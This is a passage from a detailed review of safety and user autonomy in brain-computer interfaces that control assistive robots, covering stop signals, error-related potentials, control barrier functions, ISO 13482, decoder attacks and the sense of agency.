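A better stop signal comes from a channel that the decoder doesn't use. Someone with a spinal cord injury who can speak should be able to say "stop". Others can clench their jaw, which the NOIR software detected without error in healthy people. They can also look at a stop button, although an accidental glance could stop the robot. A carer can hold a stop switch for any user, but only while in the room and watching, and many people want a robot so that they can spend time alone.

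The people who most need a BCI are the least likely to have a second channel of their own. Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, followed the Dutch woman for more than seven years after her operation in 2015. At first she used the implant mainly outdoors, where her eye tracker worked poorly. After about two and a half years, she began to lose control of her eye movements, and by late 2019 she had stopped using the eye tracker. For more than three years, the implant was her only way to get a carer's attention.

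Once a carer came, she answered yes-or-no questions by moving the corner of her mouth, which also let her carers check whether she had meant to call. When the mouth movements became hard to read, the carers could no longer tell real calls from false ones and began to doubt the device. Its accuracy was also falling, probably because the disease was damaging her brain. She stopped using it at night in October 2022 and altogether in March 2023.

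Her second channel was too limited to control anything, but it made the first one trustworthy. A robot for someone in her position would need to be safe even when nobody can confirm what that person wants.

### A cancel signal that chooses the other option

In the Araya kitchen study, users selected an object by gaze, and the EEG decoder chose between "pick" and "place". The chosen action turned blue on the screen, and the robot carried it out unless the user clenched their jaw to correct the choice. The label then turned red and the robot carried out the other action.

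*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes the clench as a safety mechanism for cancelling an action, but it switches to another action instead. A user who has looked at the wrong object, or has changed their mind, has no way to signal "neither". In this kitchen the damage was limited because the software ignored impossible commands. If the two options were "pour" and "drink", both would be possible, so the robot would always do one of them.

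The rule also makes the brain signal redundant. Let *p* be the accuracy of the EEG decoder and *q* the accuracy of the jaw detector, and assume that the user always responds in time. The robot does the right thing if the EEG choice is right and the detector correctly registers no clench, or if the EEG choice is wrong and the detector registers the clench:

p × q + (1 − p) × q = q

The result doesn't depend on *p*. With the study's offline figures of 59% for EEG and 96% for the jaw, the robot would act correctly 96% of the time, even if a coin toss replaced the EEG.

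Letting the clench mean "cancel and ask again" would fix the first problem but slow the user down moderately. With the same figures, each choice would take an average of 1.7 tries, and 97% of the actions carried out would be right. When the user wanted neither action, a clench would prevent the proposed one 96% of the time. The designers would also need a signal that works after the movement has begun, because their clench counted only while the label was blue.

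### Unspoken thoughts and an imagined password

Speech implants raise a different problem with starting an action, because people talk to themselves silently. A user may think "I'd love some tea" without wanting a robot to make it. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this inner speech an implant can pick up in four people with ALS or stroke.

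When participants deliberately imagined saying sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was between 26% and 54%. Imagining words produced a weaker version of the pattern of brain activity seen when participants tried to say the same words aloud. As a result, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance.

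The researchers then looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. Two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid, with no instructions about how to count. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise during each trial, which suggests that it was picking up silent counting. Another participant memorised sequences of three arrows, and the researchers could decode the arrows' directions from her brain signals while she held them in mind. But when participants thought about open questions, such as a favourite film quote, the decoder's output was mostly gibberish. The study shows that fragments of private thought can be decoded from brain signals, but the decoding fell well short of following a train of thought.

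Leaks can be reduced in two ways. For users who try to speak aloud, the researchers trained a decoder with examples of inner speech labelled as silence. In tests on recordings, it largely ignored inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. This works because a separate part of the brain signal distinguishes trying to speak from imagining it. The researchers found this difference even in a man who could move only his eyes.

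For users who prefer to imagine speaking because it is less tiring, the team added a lock so that the system decoded nothing until the user imagined a particular keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether the user had imagined the keyword 98.75% of the time, equivalent to one error in 80 attempts. The study's confidence interval extends to an error rate of almost 7%. Users have far more than 80 silent thoughts a day, so the rate of false unlocking needs a much longer test before the lock is used with a robot. The lock should also not apply to "stop", because a user in a hurry would then need the system to decode two signals correctly instead of one.

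### Brain responses to errors

The brain also responds involuntarily when a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. This response is called an error-related potential. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reports that after a person makes a wrong choice, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp usually dips about 80 milliseconds after the error, and a larger positive wave follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds. If the person learns of the error from feedback, a similar response appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback.

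This response seems like an ideal objection signal for someone who can't move, because it takes no effort, doesn't use up a command, and arrives quickly. *Errare machinale est* describes two uses for it. The software can block or reverse the command that provoked the response, or recalibrate the decoder to make the same mistake less likely.

Error-related potentials are difficult to detect in a single trial. Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies that used them with robots, all in laboratories, with average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. The lowest figure came from two people who supervised a robot choosing where to drill. That robot still ended up with 97.3% of its targets right, because people could also correct its choices with hand gestures. Another study suggested that error-related potentials could trigger an emergency stop when a robot arm crushed or dropped something,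 but the researchers analysed the signals only afterwards.

The response also weakens when people stop paying close attention. Mental arithmetic reduced it in one reviewed study, and boredom reduced it in another. A person who has watched a robotic arm do the same task many times may therefore produce a weaker signal when the arm makes a mistake.

### When automatic undo removes the wrong commands

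Even a fairly accurate error detector can do more harm than good if most commands are right. Suppose a decoder gets 77% of commands right, about as many as the Freiburg system, and an error detector judges both right and wrong commands with 69% accuracy. For every 100 commands, the results are as follows.

| Command | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 77 correct | 24 | 53 |
| 23 wrong | 16 | 7 |

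The detector raises about 40 alarms, and 24 of them are false. If the software automatically undoes every command that triggers an alarm, it removes 24 correct commands along with 16 errors. The remaining commands are more accurate, at 88%, but the user makes slower progress. In the simple model of the Freiburg menus, a goal eight steps away takes about 15 commands without automatic undo and 17 with it.

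There is a simple rule for a detector that is equally accurate on both kinds of command. If *p* is the decoder's accuracy and *s* the detector's, undo removes more errors than correct commands when

(1 − p) × s > p × (1 − s)

which simplifies to *s* > *p*. The error detector has to be more accurate than the decoder that it corrects. Undo therefore becomes less useful as decoders improve, unless the detectors improve as well.

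The rule is consistent with the best-known success of this method. Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder added an error detector to an EEG speller and tested it live with 11 people (*Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, 2012). The detector was 89.1% accurate and increased spelling speed by an average of 49%. People with low spelling accuracy gained the most. If the detector were equally accurate on right and wrong commands, it would catch about 20 of the 23 errors in the example above and remove only eight correct commands.

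Robots are a harder case than spellers. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. A robot fit for home use should make far fewer. If it makes a mistake once in 50 actions, a detector with 80% accuracy will raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Undo also can't reverse some mistakes, such as spilling tea, and the actions it can reverse tend to be those where errors matter least.

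### Slowing down and learning from errors

A gentler response to an alarm makes false alarms less disruptive. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, worked with four people with neck injuries who had electrodes in the motor cortex. They trained a simple classifier to recognise brain activity that occurred when a cursor was moving away from its target. During live control, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value whenever the classifier detected an error.

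When the classifier raises an alarm, the software slows the cursor for a moment, which gives the user time to change direction if the alarm is correct. The user can still see where the cursor is heading, which wouldn't be possible if the software stopped it, as happened in an earlier experiment with monkeys. Control improved for all four participants, although on different measures. The classifier also helped in tasks it hadn't been trained on, such as clicking and dragging.

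The brain activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move the wrong way, possibly because participants could see that it was about to go off course. Including that period in the training data let the classifier detect errors sooner without a significant loss of accuracy. The team tested only cursors, but slowing down when the classifier detects an error would suit a robot arm too. However, a false alarm could slow an urgent movement away from the user's face.

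Training a robot can tolerate an even less accurate detector, because the software can average many responses to the same behaviour. With a detector that is right 69% of the time, a majority of 15 independent judgements would be right about 94% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) argues that earlier systems wasted information by treating error-related potentials as yes-or-no alarms. The alternative is to use the decoded probability of an error as a graded penalty. In simplified form:

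reward = task reward − w × P(error)

The weight *w* determines how much the person's reactions count compared with reaching the goal. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used this kind of feedback to train an arm with seven joints to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster than with a reward for success alone, and with some weights it also succeeded more often. With the best weight, learning was faster for every participant. But that weight was found by comparing results, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which weight suits a new task. Someone also has to watch the robot make many mistakes, which is likely to cause the boredom that weakens the signal.

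Brain signals may also add little to what the robot's own sensors can provide. Fiederer, Völker and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Brain-Computer-Interfacing for Human-Compliant Robots*, asked three people to continuously rate a robot arm as it simulated bringing them a drink. The software predicted their ratings better from the position of the robot's hand than from their EEG. All three disliked the hand moving above and behind their heads, where they couldn't see it. A developer could program the arm to avoid that area without recording anyone's brain signals.

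## Limiting physical harm and deliberate interference

Several safeguards that need no brain signal can be built into the robot, such as keeping the arm out of the space behind the user's head. They apply to every command, whether the user meant it, the decoder misread it or someone tampered with it. These limits can prevent many injuries caused by movement, but they do little to stop the robot from bringing the wrong item, even if it moves gently.

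### Limits on speed, force and space

A speed limit gives people more time to react and makes collisions milder. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an arm moving at 5 cm a second, the limit in the UCLA study, hits with 1/400 of the energy it would have at 1 metre a second. The drawback is that the arm takes 12 seconds to reach a cup 60 cm away.

A force limit stops the arm when it pushes harder than a set value. This works well for a padded gripper against a shoulder but less well for a fork, which concentrates the force on a few small points. The force needed to spear a piece of carrot may also be enough to hurt someone's gums. Designers can set a different limit for each step, but a mistake about which step the robot has reached then becomes dangerous.

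A bounded workspace keeps a robotic arm out of areas it does not need to reach. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* describes a six-sided area of table, about 45 cm by 62 cm, that the gripper could not leave. After each pick or place, the arm also had to wait five seconds before it could start another. It could still move during the pause, probably so that participants could steer away from a block they had just put down. A similar pause before feeding would give users time to object only if it were long enough for them to issue a command, which took a user of the Freiburg menus about nine seconds. Neither measure could prevent the arm from picking up a wrong block, because the wrong blocks were also inside the permitted area.

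Collision checking compares the planned path with a camera's map of the surroundings and rejects any path that would hit something. The map is always slightly out of date because processing an image takes time. UCLA's software took 350 to 400 milliseconds to find the blocks and crosses in an image. In 0.4 seconds, a robot arm moving at 5 cm a second travels 2 cm, but a person's head jerking forward at 50 cm a second during a cough travels 20 cm.

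Tests of the sensors may not cover wheelchair users either. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a standard for driverless industrial trucks that uses two dark cylinders to represent a standing and a lying person, and neither resembles someone sitting in a wheelchair behind a tray.

### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed limit can be needlessly slow far from the user and still too fast near her face. A control barrier function makes the limit depend on how close the robot is to danger. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state where h(x) ≥ 0. A robot that starts in this set stays there if its movements always satisfy

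dh/dt ≥ −γ × h(x)

where γ is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further.

Suppose a robot carries a cup straight towards a woman's face and has to stay at least 10 cm away until she asks to drink. If d is the distance in centimetres, then h = d − 10. When the cup approaches at speed v, h falls at the same speed, so the condition becomes

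v ≤ γ × (d − 10)

With γ set to 1 per second, a decoded command to approach at 15 cm a second has the following effect.

| Distance from face | Fastest approach allowed | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 30 cm/s | 15 cm/s, as commanded |
| 20 cm | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 12 cm | 2 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 0 cm/s | Stops |

The software carries out the permitted movement closest to the command, so it leaves commands to move away unchanged. The cup will still stop at 10 cm even if the decoder is wrong every time.

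This guarantee depends on how quickly the arm can respond and how accurate the measurements are. A real arm can't change speed instantly, so the condition has to allow for braking. If the camera places the woman's mouth 4 cm farther away than it is, the cup stops 6 cm from it. If she leans forward at speed w, the limit becomes γ × (d − 10) − w. At 12 cm, with her head moving at 5 cm a second, the limit is −3 cm a second, so the arm has to back away. Drinking requires contact, so for the last few centimetres the designer has to remove the 10 cm boundary and rely on low speed and low force.

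The robot arms in the Araya kitchen simulation used control barrier functions to stay within safety limits. According to *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, these functions added negligible computation. The paper leaves collision-aware driving of the wheeled bases for future work. The limits couldn't prevent the wrong deliveries at the highest automation level, because an arm can carry soup instead of pasta without breaking them. They also don't guarantee a good grip. The robots picked up a wine glass in 97.7% of attempts but the pasta in only 71.9%. The simulation put the object back after each failure, but in a real kitchen a failed grip could spill hot pasta on someone.

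### Eating a pastry with two robot arms

In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, Handelman, Osborn and colleagues (2022) tested such limits with a real fork and knife close to the participant's face. He was a 49-year-old man with a neck injury who could move his shoulders and elbows but could hardly move his fingers. He had six electrode arrays in the cortex on both sides of his brain. One robot arm held the fork and the other held the knife.

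The robot did most of the task, and the man took over where his preferences mattered, choosing which part of the pastry to stab, where to cut it and when to put the piece in his mouth. Positioning and turning two hands takes 12 separate controls, and he had at most four at a time. In tests on recordings, the decoder identified his attempted gestures 63.5% of the time for the left hand and 67.6% for the right, compared with 20% for guessing. With a decoder that poor, safety depended heavily on the limits on the arms.

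At each step the participant controlled, the software kept the fork or knife inside a box around a preset point, such as a spot in front of his mouth. The team tuned the arm's speed so that it wasn't too slow but didn't overshoot. A filter ignored very brief gestures, which were often noise. With the published settings, though, it would accept a false gesture lasting about 50 milliseconds as deliberate. Each decoder output averaged 240 milliseconds of signal, and a new one came every 30 milliseconds, so a single burst of noise could easily produce a false gesture that long.

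A pause could also cause an error. At most steps, the software waited for a gesture and then treated the step as finished after 1.1 seconds without one, even if the man had only stopped to think. The design was more careful at the end, where the robot held the food in front of his face and he had to move it into his mouth himself. But all four gestures for each hand meant directions, and none was reserved for telling the robot to take the food away.

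The man cut off a piece of pastry and got it to his face in seven of 37 trials. In another seven the food fell off the fork, and the team stopped 11 because the fork never touched the pastry. The paper doesn't explain how the other 12 ended. Most of the trials were for tuning the system, so this success rate is a poor estimate of how well it would work afterwards. In one of the seven successful trials, the piece was too large to eat in one bite. ALS often weakens swallowing, and a piece that large could choke someone with that problem, even though the arm carried it to the right place at a safe speed.

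The robot also relied on preset positions for the plate, the food and the man's mouth, so the box would not have moved if he had slid down in his chair. Handelman and colleagues want later versions to track all three with cameras.

### The hazards of one drink

A drink can go wrong at every step, and a different check catches each problem.

| Step | Hazard | Check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
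| Choosing | The decoder or copilot picks the wrong drink, or a medicine | Show the choice and wait for confirmation | A false confirmation, or a cup with the wrong contents |
| Grasping | The gripper crushes the cup or knocks it over | Force limit, camera check of the grip | A slippery cup |
| Carrying | The arm hits someone or spills the drink | Bounded workspace, speed limit, collision checking | Objects and people the camera misses |
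| Approaching the face | The cup hits her teeth or eye | Control barrier function, low force | A sudden head movement, a wrong estimate of where her mouth is |
| Tipping | She chokes, gets scalded or no longer wants the drink | Temperature sensor, small sips, a signal she has to keep sending | A false "go", trouble swallowing |
| Withdrawing | The cup pulls at her lips, or leaves too early | Force limit, a way to ask for more | A missed request |

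The robot's own sensors can handle most of the middle of the table. The beginning and end require information about the person that the arm's position and speed don't provide, such as which drink she meant or whether she still wants it.

Stopping isn't always safe. For example, an arm that freezes with a tipped cup at the user's lips keeps pouring. If the robot loses the user's signal while the cup is tipped, it should level the cup and then draw it back slowly. A false interruption does little harm because the user can ask for another sip, so the designer can make the robot withdraw readily.

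Some of the best safeguards are steps a carer can take without changing the robot, such as serving drinks lukewarm, using a cup with a lid and keeping medicines out of the arm's reach. If the robot fetches 20 items a day and brings the wrong one 2% of the time, even after a confirmation, it will make 146 mistakes a year. If one in 20 of those mistakes involves a medicine, the robot will bring the user the wrong item from the medicine cupboard about seven times a year, unless someone locks it.

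A robot can cause physical harm without touching anyone. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* gives the example of a rubbish-collecting robot that takes away a person's medical supplies.

### What ISO 13482 covers

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots that help people at home. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards and reduce risks to an acceptable level through safe design, protective measures and instructions for users. Its chapter on control systems covers stopping, speed, force, sensing of surroundings and limits on the space where the robot operates. When the standard was published, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain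 or injury in a collision, so it couldn't simply adopt a safe impact force.

It doesn't apply to robots that are medical devices, so it could exclude a feeding arm sold as treatment for paralysis, even though it would cover the same arm sold as a household helper.

The standard comes closest to addressing misread intentions in its section on "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", which seems to cover a copilot that picks the wrong cup. BSI, the British standards body, sells a companion report with methods for testing how reliable such decisions are. A robot that correctly carries out a wrongly decoded command is harder to place, because the robot's own decision was correct and the error occurred earlier, in the decoding. The standard's table of contents has no heading for that case, so a manufacturer would probably have to deal with it in the general risk assessment.

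That assessment could also be wrong if it assumes an able-bodied user. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* explains that how reliable a safety function must be depends on how severe an injury would be, how long people are exposed and whether they can avoid the harm. A paralysed user often can't step back from a slow arm as a visitor could, so the same arm needs more reliable safeguards for her.

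Two other gaps concern the user's experience. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) classes the hazards in the standard as safety hazards, not ethical ones, and *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) finds that the standard doesn't appear to address psychological and emotional safety. Britain's BS 8611 covers ethical risks, but only as guidance.

A second edition, widened to cover service robots in homes and businesses, was awaiting formal approval in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. It still excludes medical uses. The contents list of ISO's 2024 draft includes mental stress, protection from unintended operation, a semi-autonomous mode and cyber security. Protection from unintended operation is listed under manual control devices, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of buttons pressed by accident. A decoder that detects a command while the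 user is asleep also causes unintended operation, though no button is pressed.

### Attacks on decoders

Someone can also cause decoding errors on purpose. A neural network combines thousands of voltage readings, so changes too small to notice can alter its output if they all push it in the same direction. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on privacy and security in BCIs, cites an earlier team's finding that such disturbances significantly reduce the accuracy of EEG decoders. Waiting until several windows give the same command protects against random errors but may not help here, because a steady disturbance can produce the same wrong command in every window.

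In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) caused errors on three datasets, both by disturbing the signals that reached a trained decoder and by tampering with its training. Tampering with training can leave a backdoor, where the decoder works normally until a particular pattern appears in the signal. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor. Developers who use pretrained networks or shared recordings are more exposed because they can't vouch for all the data.

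These are laboratory results on recorded signals and aren't evidence that anyone has attacked a patient's device. An attacker would need access to the signal, the training data or the equipment, while the Freiburg decoder got about 23% of its commands wrong with nobody interfering. For now, accidental errors seem the more pressing problem for a robot's user. That could change if thousands of people rely on the same decoder, because one successful attack might then affect many of them.

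The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add disturbed signals with the correct labels to the training data. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) cites two studies in which conventional adversarial training usually led to a clear loss of accuracy on undisturbed signals. If accuracy fell five points, from 77% to 72%, reaching a goal eight steps away in the Freiburg menus would take about 18 commands instead of 15. The extra commands are a lot to ask of someone who tires quickly, especially when the attack may never happen.

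Newer methods try to avoid this trade-off. ABAT aligns the EEG recordings to make them more alike, then applies adversarial training. According to *SAFE*, this improves accuracy on both disturbed and undisturbed signals. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) reports that, on two datasets, a small custom network stayed more accurate under attack than three established ones, including EEGNet. Those tests used one family of attacks, so the advantage might not hold against another. Developers can also add a detector that rejects suspicious signals, but its false alarms would block some genuine commands.

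### Insecure links and updates

An attacker who could change commands on their way from the decoder to the robot wouldn't need to fool the decoder. A false software update could do more damage by replacing the decoder or removing the robot's speed limit. The usual defences are to encrypt the wireless link, make each device prove its identity and have the robot reject any update without the manufacturer's digital signature. Strict access rules can also harm the user if a carer can't get the robot working again at night because a certificate has expired.

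Engineers can reduce the damage from a successful attack by enforcing speed, force and workspace limits on a separate controller that decoder updates can't change. An attacker who took over the decoder could still make the robot bring the wrong drink, but couldn't make it swing the cup at the user's face at full speed.

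## What AI assistance does to the user's autonomy

A robot can stay within every speed and force limit and still leave its user with little say over what happens. How much say the user has is hard to measure, partly because the terms are imprecise. According to *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), researchers who study how people use computers often treat "agency" and "control" as the same thing. For someone who depends on a robot, these words cover four things that don't always change together.

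### Four meanings of control

User autonomy is the ability to form goals and have actions follow from them. It depends most directly on authorship of goals, which means deciding what the arm should achieve. Independence from caregivers (being able to do something without another person's help), control over movement (deciding how the arm moves from moment to moment) and the sense of agency (the feeling of having caused an action) also matter. For example, a person who can't eat without a caregiver has fewer goals within reach.

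Assistance can raise one of these and lower another. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a feeding robot with ten people who had limited movement. One participant, who also had access to a robot arm with no automation, estimated that using it to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth took about 45 minutes. The feeding robot averaged a minute and a half per trial.

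| | He steers the arm | He names the fruit and the robot feeds him | The robot also picks the fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from caregivers | Low, because nobody can live on meals that slow | Higher, though someone still cuts up the fruit | Higher |
| Control over movement | High | Low | Low |
| Authorship of goals | High | High | Low |

With the robot's help, he gives up control of the fork but gains a great deal of independence, and he still decides what to eat. He would lose that choice too if he used the option to have the robot pick a piece at random. The table omits the sense of agency because it has to be measured by experiment and can't be determined from a robot's design.

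### Automation and the sense of agency

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it, but they may give the answer they think is expected. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted deliberately than when something else moved their hand. If someone's estimates of the same delay get longer, their sense of agency has probably weakened.

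Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, who supervised a simulated aircraft. When another plane blocked the route, the steps were to choose a new heading, dial it in and engage it with a button. At the lowest automation level, the participant did all three. At the second level the computer chose the heading, at the third it also dialled it in, and at the highest it did everything while the participant watched. Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds later, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

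With each step up in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings for how much they had caused the manoeuvre. Even among the three levels that ended with the same button press, participants felt less that their press had caused the outcome when the computer had done the earlier steps. A BCI user who only sends "go" after a copilot has picked the goal is in much the same position. The evidence is limited because automation made no significant difference to time estimates at the shortest delay, and each person gave only one rating per level.

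In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) ran a similar test with an assistive arm. Their 24 participants used a joystick to bring the gripper to a small can, without knowing how much the software was helping. The software did 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the steering. Even at 100%, the arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick, so participants could always stop it. After a grasp at each level, they rated statements about their experience, including whether they felt they were controlling the arm.

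As the robot's share rose, agency scores fell and the arm's path got shorter. Across 120 grasps, path length and agency had a correlation of 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route. The robot's share changed both, so this doesn't mean that a longer route creates the feeling. Some heavily assisted grasps had both a nearly ideal path and an agency score above neutral. The researchers warn against applying the results directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

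One proposal is for a robot to monitor its user's sense of agency by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement. That makes sense for a joystick, which registers what the hand did. With a BCI, the robot can only compare the movement with the decoded command. If the decoder outputs "left" when the user wants to go right, and a copilot steers right anyway, the angle is large even though the arm is moving the way she wants.

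More assistance doesn't always weaken the user's sense of agency. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, Aoyagi, Wen and colleagues (2021) disturbed healthy people's hand control with a delay or a weight on the wrist. Participants' sense of agency rose when they were shown a virtual object halfway between where the hand was and where it should have been. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* cites an experiment in which a low level of computer assistance supported agency and a high level reduced it, even when it helped people reach their goals. Results with brain signals are less clear. The Araya kitchen study, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, reports a significantly worse sense of agency at its lowest automation level, but its pairwise comparisons don't support this.

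A user's sense of control may depend as much on what the AI affects as on how much it helps. David, Skoruppa and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, had people tap a finger to make a sound while they watched a virtual hand copy the tap. Disturbing the sound reduced their sense of agency more than disturbing the hand's movement. If the same is true of robots, a user may not mind which route the arm takes to the right cup, but may feel much less in control when it reaches the wrong one.

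A weak sense of agency could also make a robot less safe. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes a proposal that operators who no longer feel in control are worse at taking over when automation fails, and gives the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. The user of a feeding robot similarly has to intervene if it moves the fork toward her cheek. The link between sense of agency and safety is a hypothesis, though, and a user who feels fully in control might also pay too little attention.

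### Feeling in control of a random cursor

In the joystick and flight experiments, people knew what their hands had done. BCI users have to judge their control mostly by watching the device, because imagining a movement produces no feeling of a limb moving.

*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) showed how unreliable that judgement can be. Fifteen healthy people wore EEG caps and imagined clasping their left or right hand to push a cursor towards the side an arrow had indicated. After each trial, they said whether they had felt in control of the cursor. The researchers secretly delayed the cursor's movements in some trials, and in one of their two experiments they also reversed its direction. In other trials, they moved the cursor at random, regardless of the brain signal.

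| What moved the cursor | Trials in which people felt in control |
|---|---|
| The decoded signal, with no added delay | 84% |
| The decoded signal, 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| The decoded signal, reversed | 20–34% |
| Random numbers | 39% |

The first three rows come from the experiment with eight people, and the last combines both experiments. In the random trials, people's answers depended on how often the cursor happened to move in the indicated direction. They were about equally likely to say yes or no when it did so 65% of the time.

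Reversing the cursor let the researchers separate what the decoder did from what people saw. In a trial where the decoder was mostly wrong, the reversed cursor moved mostly the right way, and people tended to feel in control. After the researchers accounted for the cursor's movement, decoder accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in people's answers. A copilot that corrects decoding errors could likewise give its user a strong sense of agency when the brain signal is contributing least.

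People also denied being in control when they were. With the longest delay, they did so in 42% of trials, even though the brain signal fully controlled the cursor. Added delays of a second or less made no significant difference, perhaps because users already expect a BCI to be slow. Other studies, however, have found that delays of 0.15 to 0.3 seconds can disturb people's sense of agency over ordinary body movements.

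In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) argue, more reassuringly, that the sense of agency over a BCI may not be an illusion. They ran two studies, each with 30 healthy people, in which imagining a hand movement made a robotic hand press a key. After each press, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they felt the hand had moved by their own will. People with more accurate decoders reported more control, even though the researchers never told them how accurate their decoders were. Accuracy accounted for about 19% of the variation in felt control in the first study and 9% in the second.

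The two results are compatible. In Caspar's studies only the decoder moved the hand, so someone with a good decoder saw it move when they wanted it to. Evans and colleagues separated what people saw from what they intended, and the sense of agency followed what they saw. The sense of agency is therefore a reasonable guide to control when only the decoder moves the device, but a poor one when software can produce the right movement by itself.

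Caspar's evidence that a robotic hand feels like one's own is weaker. On average, participants estimated the same delay between a key press and a tone with the robotic hand as with their real one, which the researchers took as a sign of similar agency. But at the shortest delay they estimated 290 milliseconds with the robotic hand and 210 with their own, and at the longest, 541 and 624. The robotic-hand estimates were closer to the middle, as they would be if people were just less sure of the timing. The studies also had no condition in which the hand moved without the participant, so they can't show how much agency the estimates reflect.

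*Mine Works Better* reviews experiments in which software faked some or all of BCI users' successes. People felt agency even when they had no control over when the device responded. In one experiment, adding enough fake successes to raise the apparent success rate from 80% to 90% increased agency ratings from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. Overly positive feedback helped people who had been doing badly, but those who had been doing well later performed worse. A copilot that corrects every error without the user noticing might likewise stop the user from learning to produce a better signal, although these studies didn't test copilots.

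Users don't always believe they are in full control. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven users of a consumer EEG headset reported only partial or low control, and one wondered whether the computer had sometimes acted instead of them.

Feeling in control of a device doesn't prove that the user controls it. Suppose a man wants his wheelchair to take him to the window nine mornings in ten and to the garden on the tenth. A chair that always drives to the window, regardless of his brain signals, will match his wishes 90% of the time. A chair that follows an 80% accurate decoder will match them 80% of the time. If his sense of agency depends on the match, he'll feel more in control of the first chair until he wants to go to the garden. Control means that the chair would have gone elsewhere if he had wanted it to, and he can't observe that on a morning when he wants the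 window.

Researchers who test copilots should therefore measure users' control and their feeling of control separately. They could adapt a method from *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, in which a paralysed man with an implant attempted hand movements and received feedback that matched or contradicted them. Some of the feedback came from electrical stimulation that moved his own hand. Researchers could vary how often the copilot overrules the decoder and ask users when they noticed.

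### What disabled users say

Interviews with BCI users agree with the experiments in one respect: people felt in control when the device worked. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people aged 24 to 77 who had tried BCIs in medical research. Eight had managed to operate one. A man who estimated that 95% of his commands worked said he was still the one acting when the other 5% went wrong.

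When errors occurred, two men who had used EEG systems for email and painting assumed they hadn't concentrated hard enough, though one also suspected the measurements. The two people with implants and robot arms were readier to blame the equipment. One of them, whom the researchers call Nicole, said the technical team usually had to find the fault because her brain was doing what it should. Users who wrongly blame their own concentration may put up with a decoder that needs recalibrating.

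Independence wasn't always what participants valued most. Nicole went to the laboratory three days a week, and when the study ended she missed her colleagues and having a job more than the arm. Most of the others could still use eye trackers, joysticks or voice software, and few saw a BCI as a realistic replacement. All nine had volunteered for experiments, so they may be more enthusiastic about technology than other disabled people.

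Feeding robots provide more evidence about how much automation people want, though their users gave commands by voice, switch or tablet instead of brain signals. In Bhattacharjee's study, participants using the least automated version decided how to spear the fruit, how to angle it towards the mouth and when to approach. Other versions automated one of these decisions, sometimes with a deliberate mistake. Participants had no significant preference between the versions.

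The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a real preference. Collier and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that people tended to prefer more effort and more control, because the study found only a non-significant trend. The study also did not compare automation with steering, because the robot carried out every movement in all the versions.

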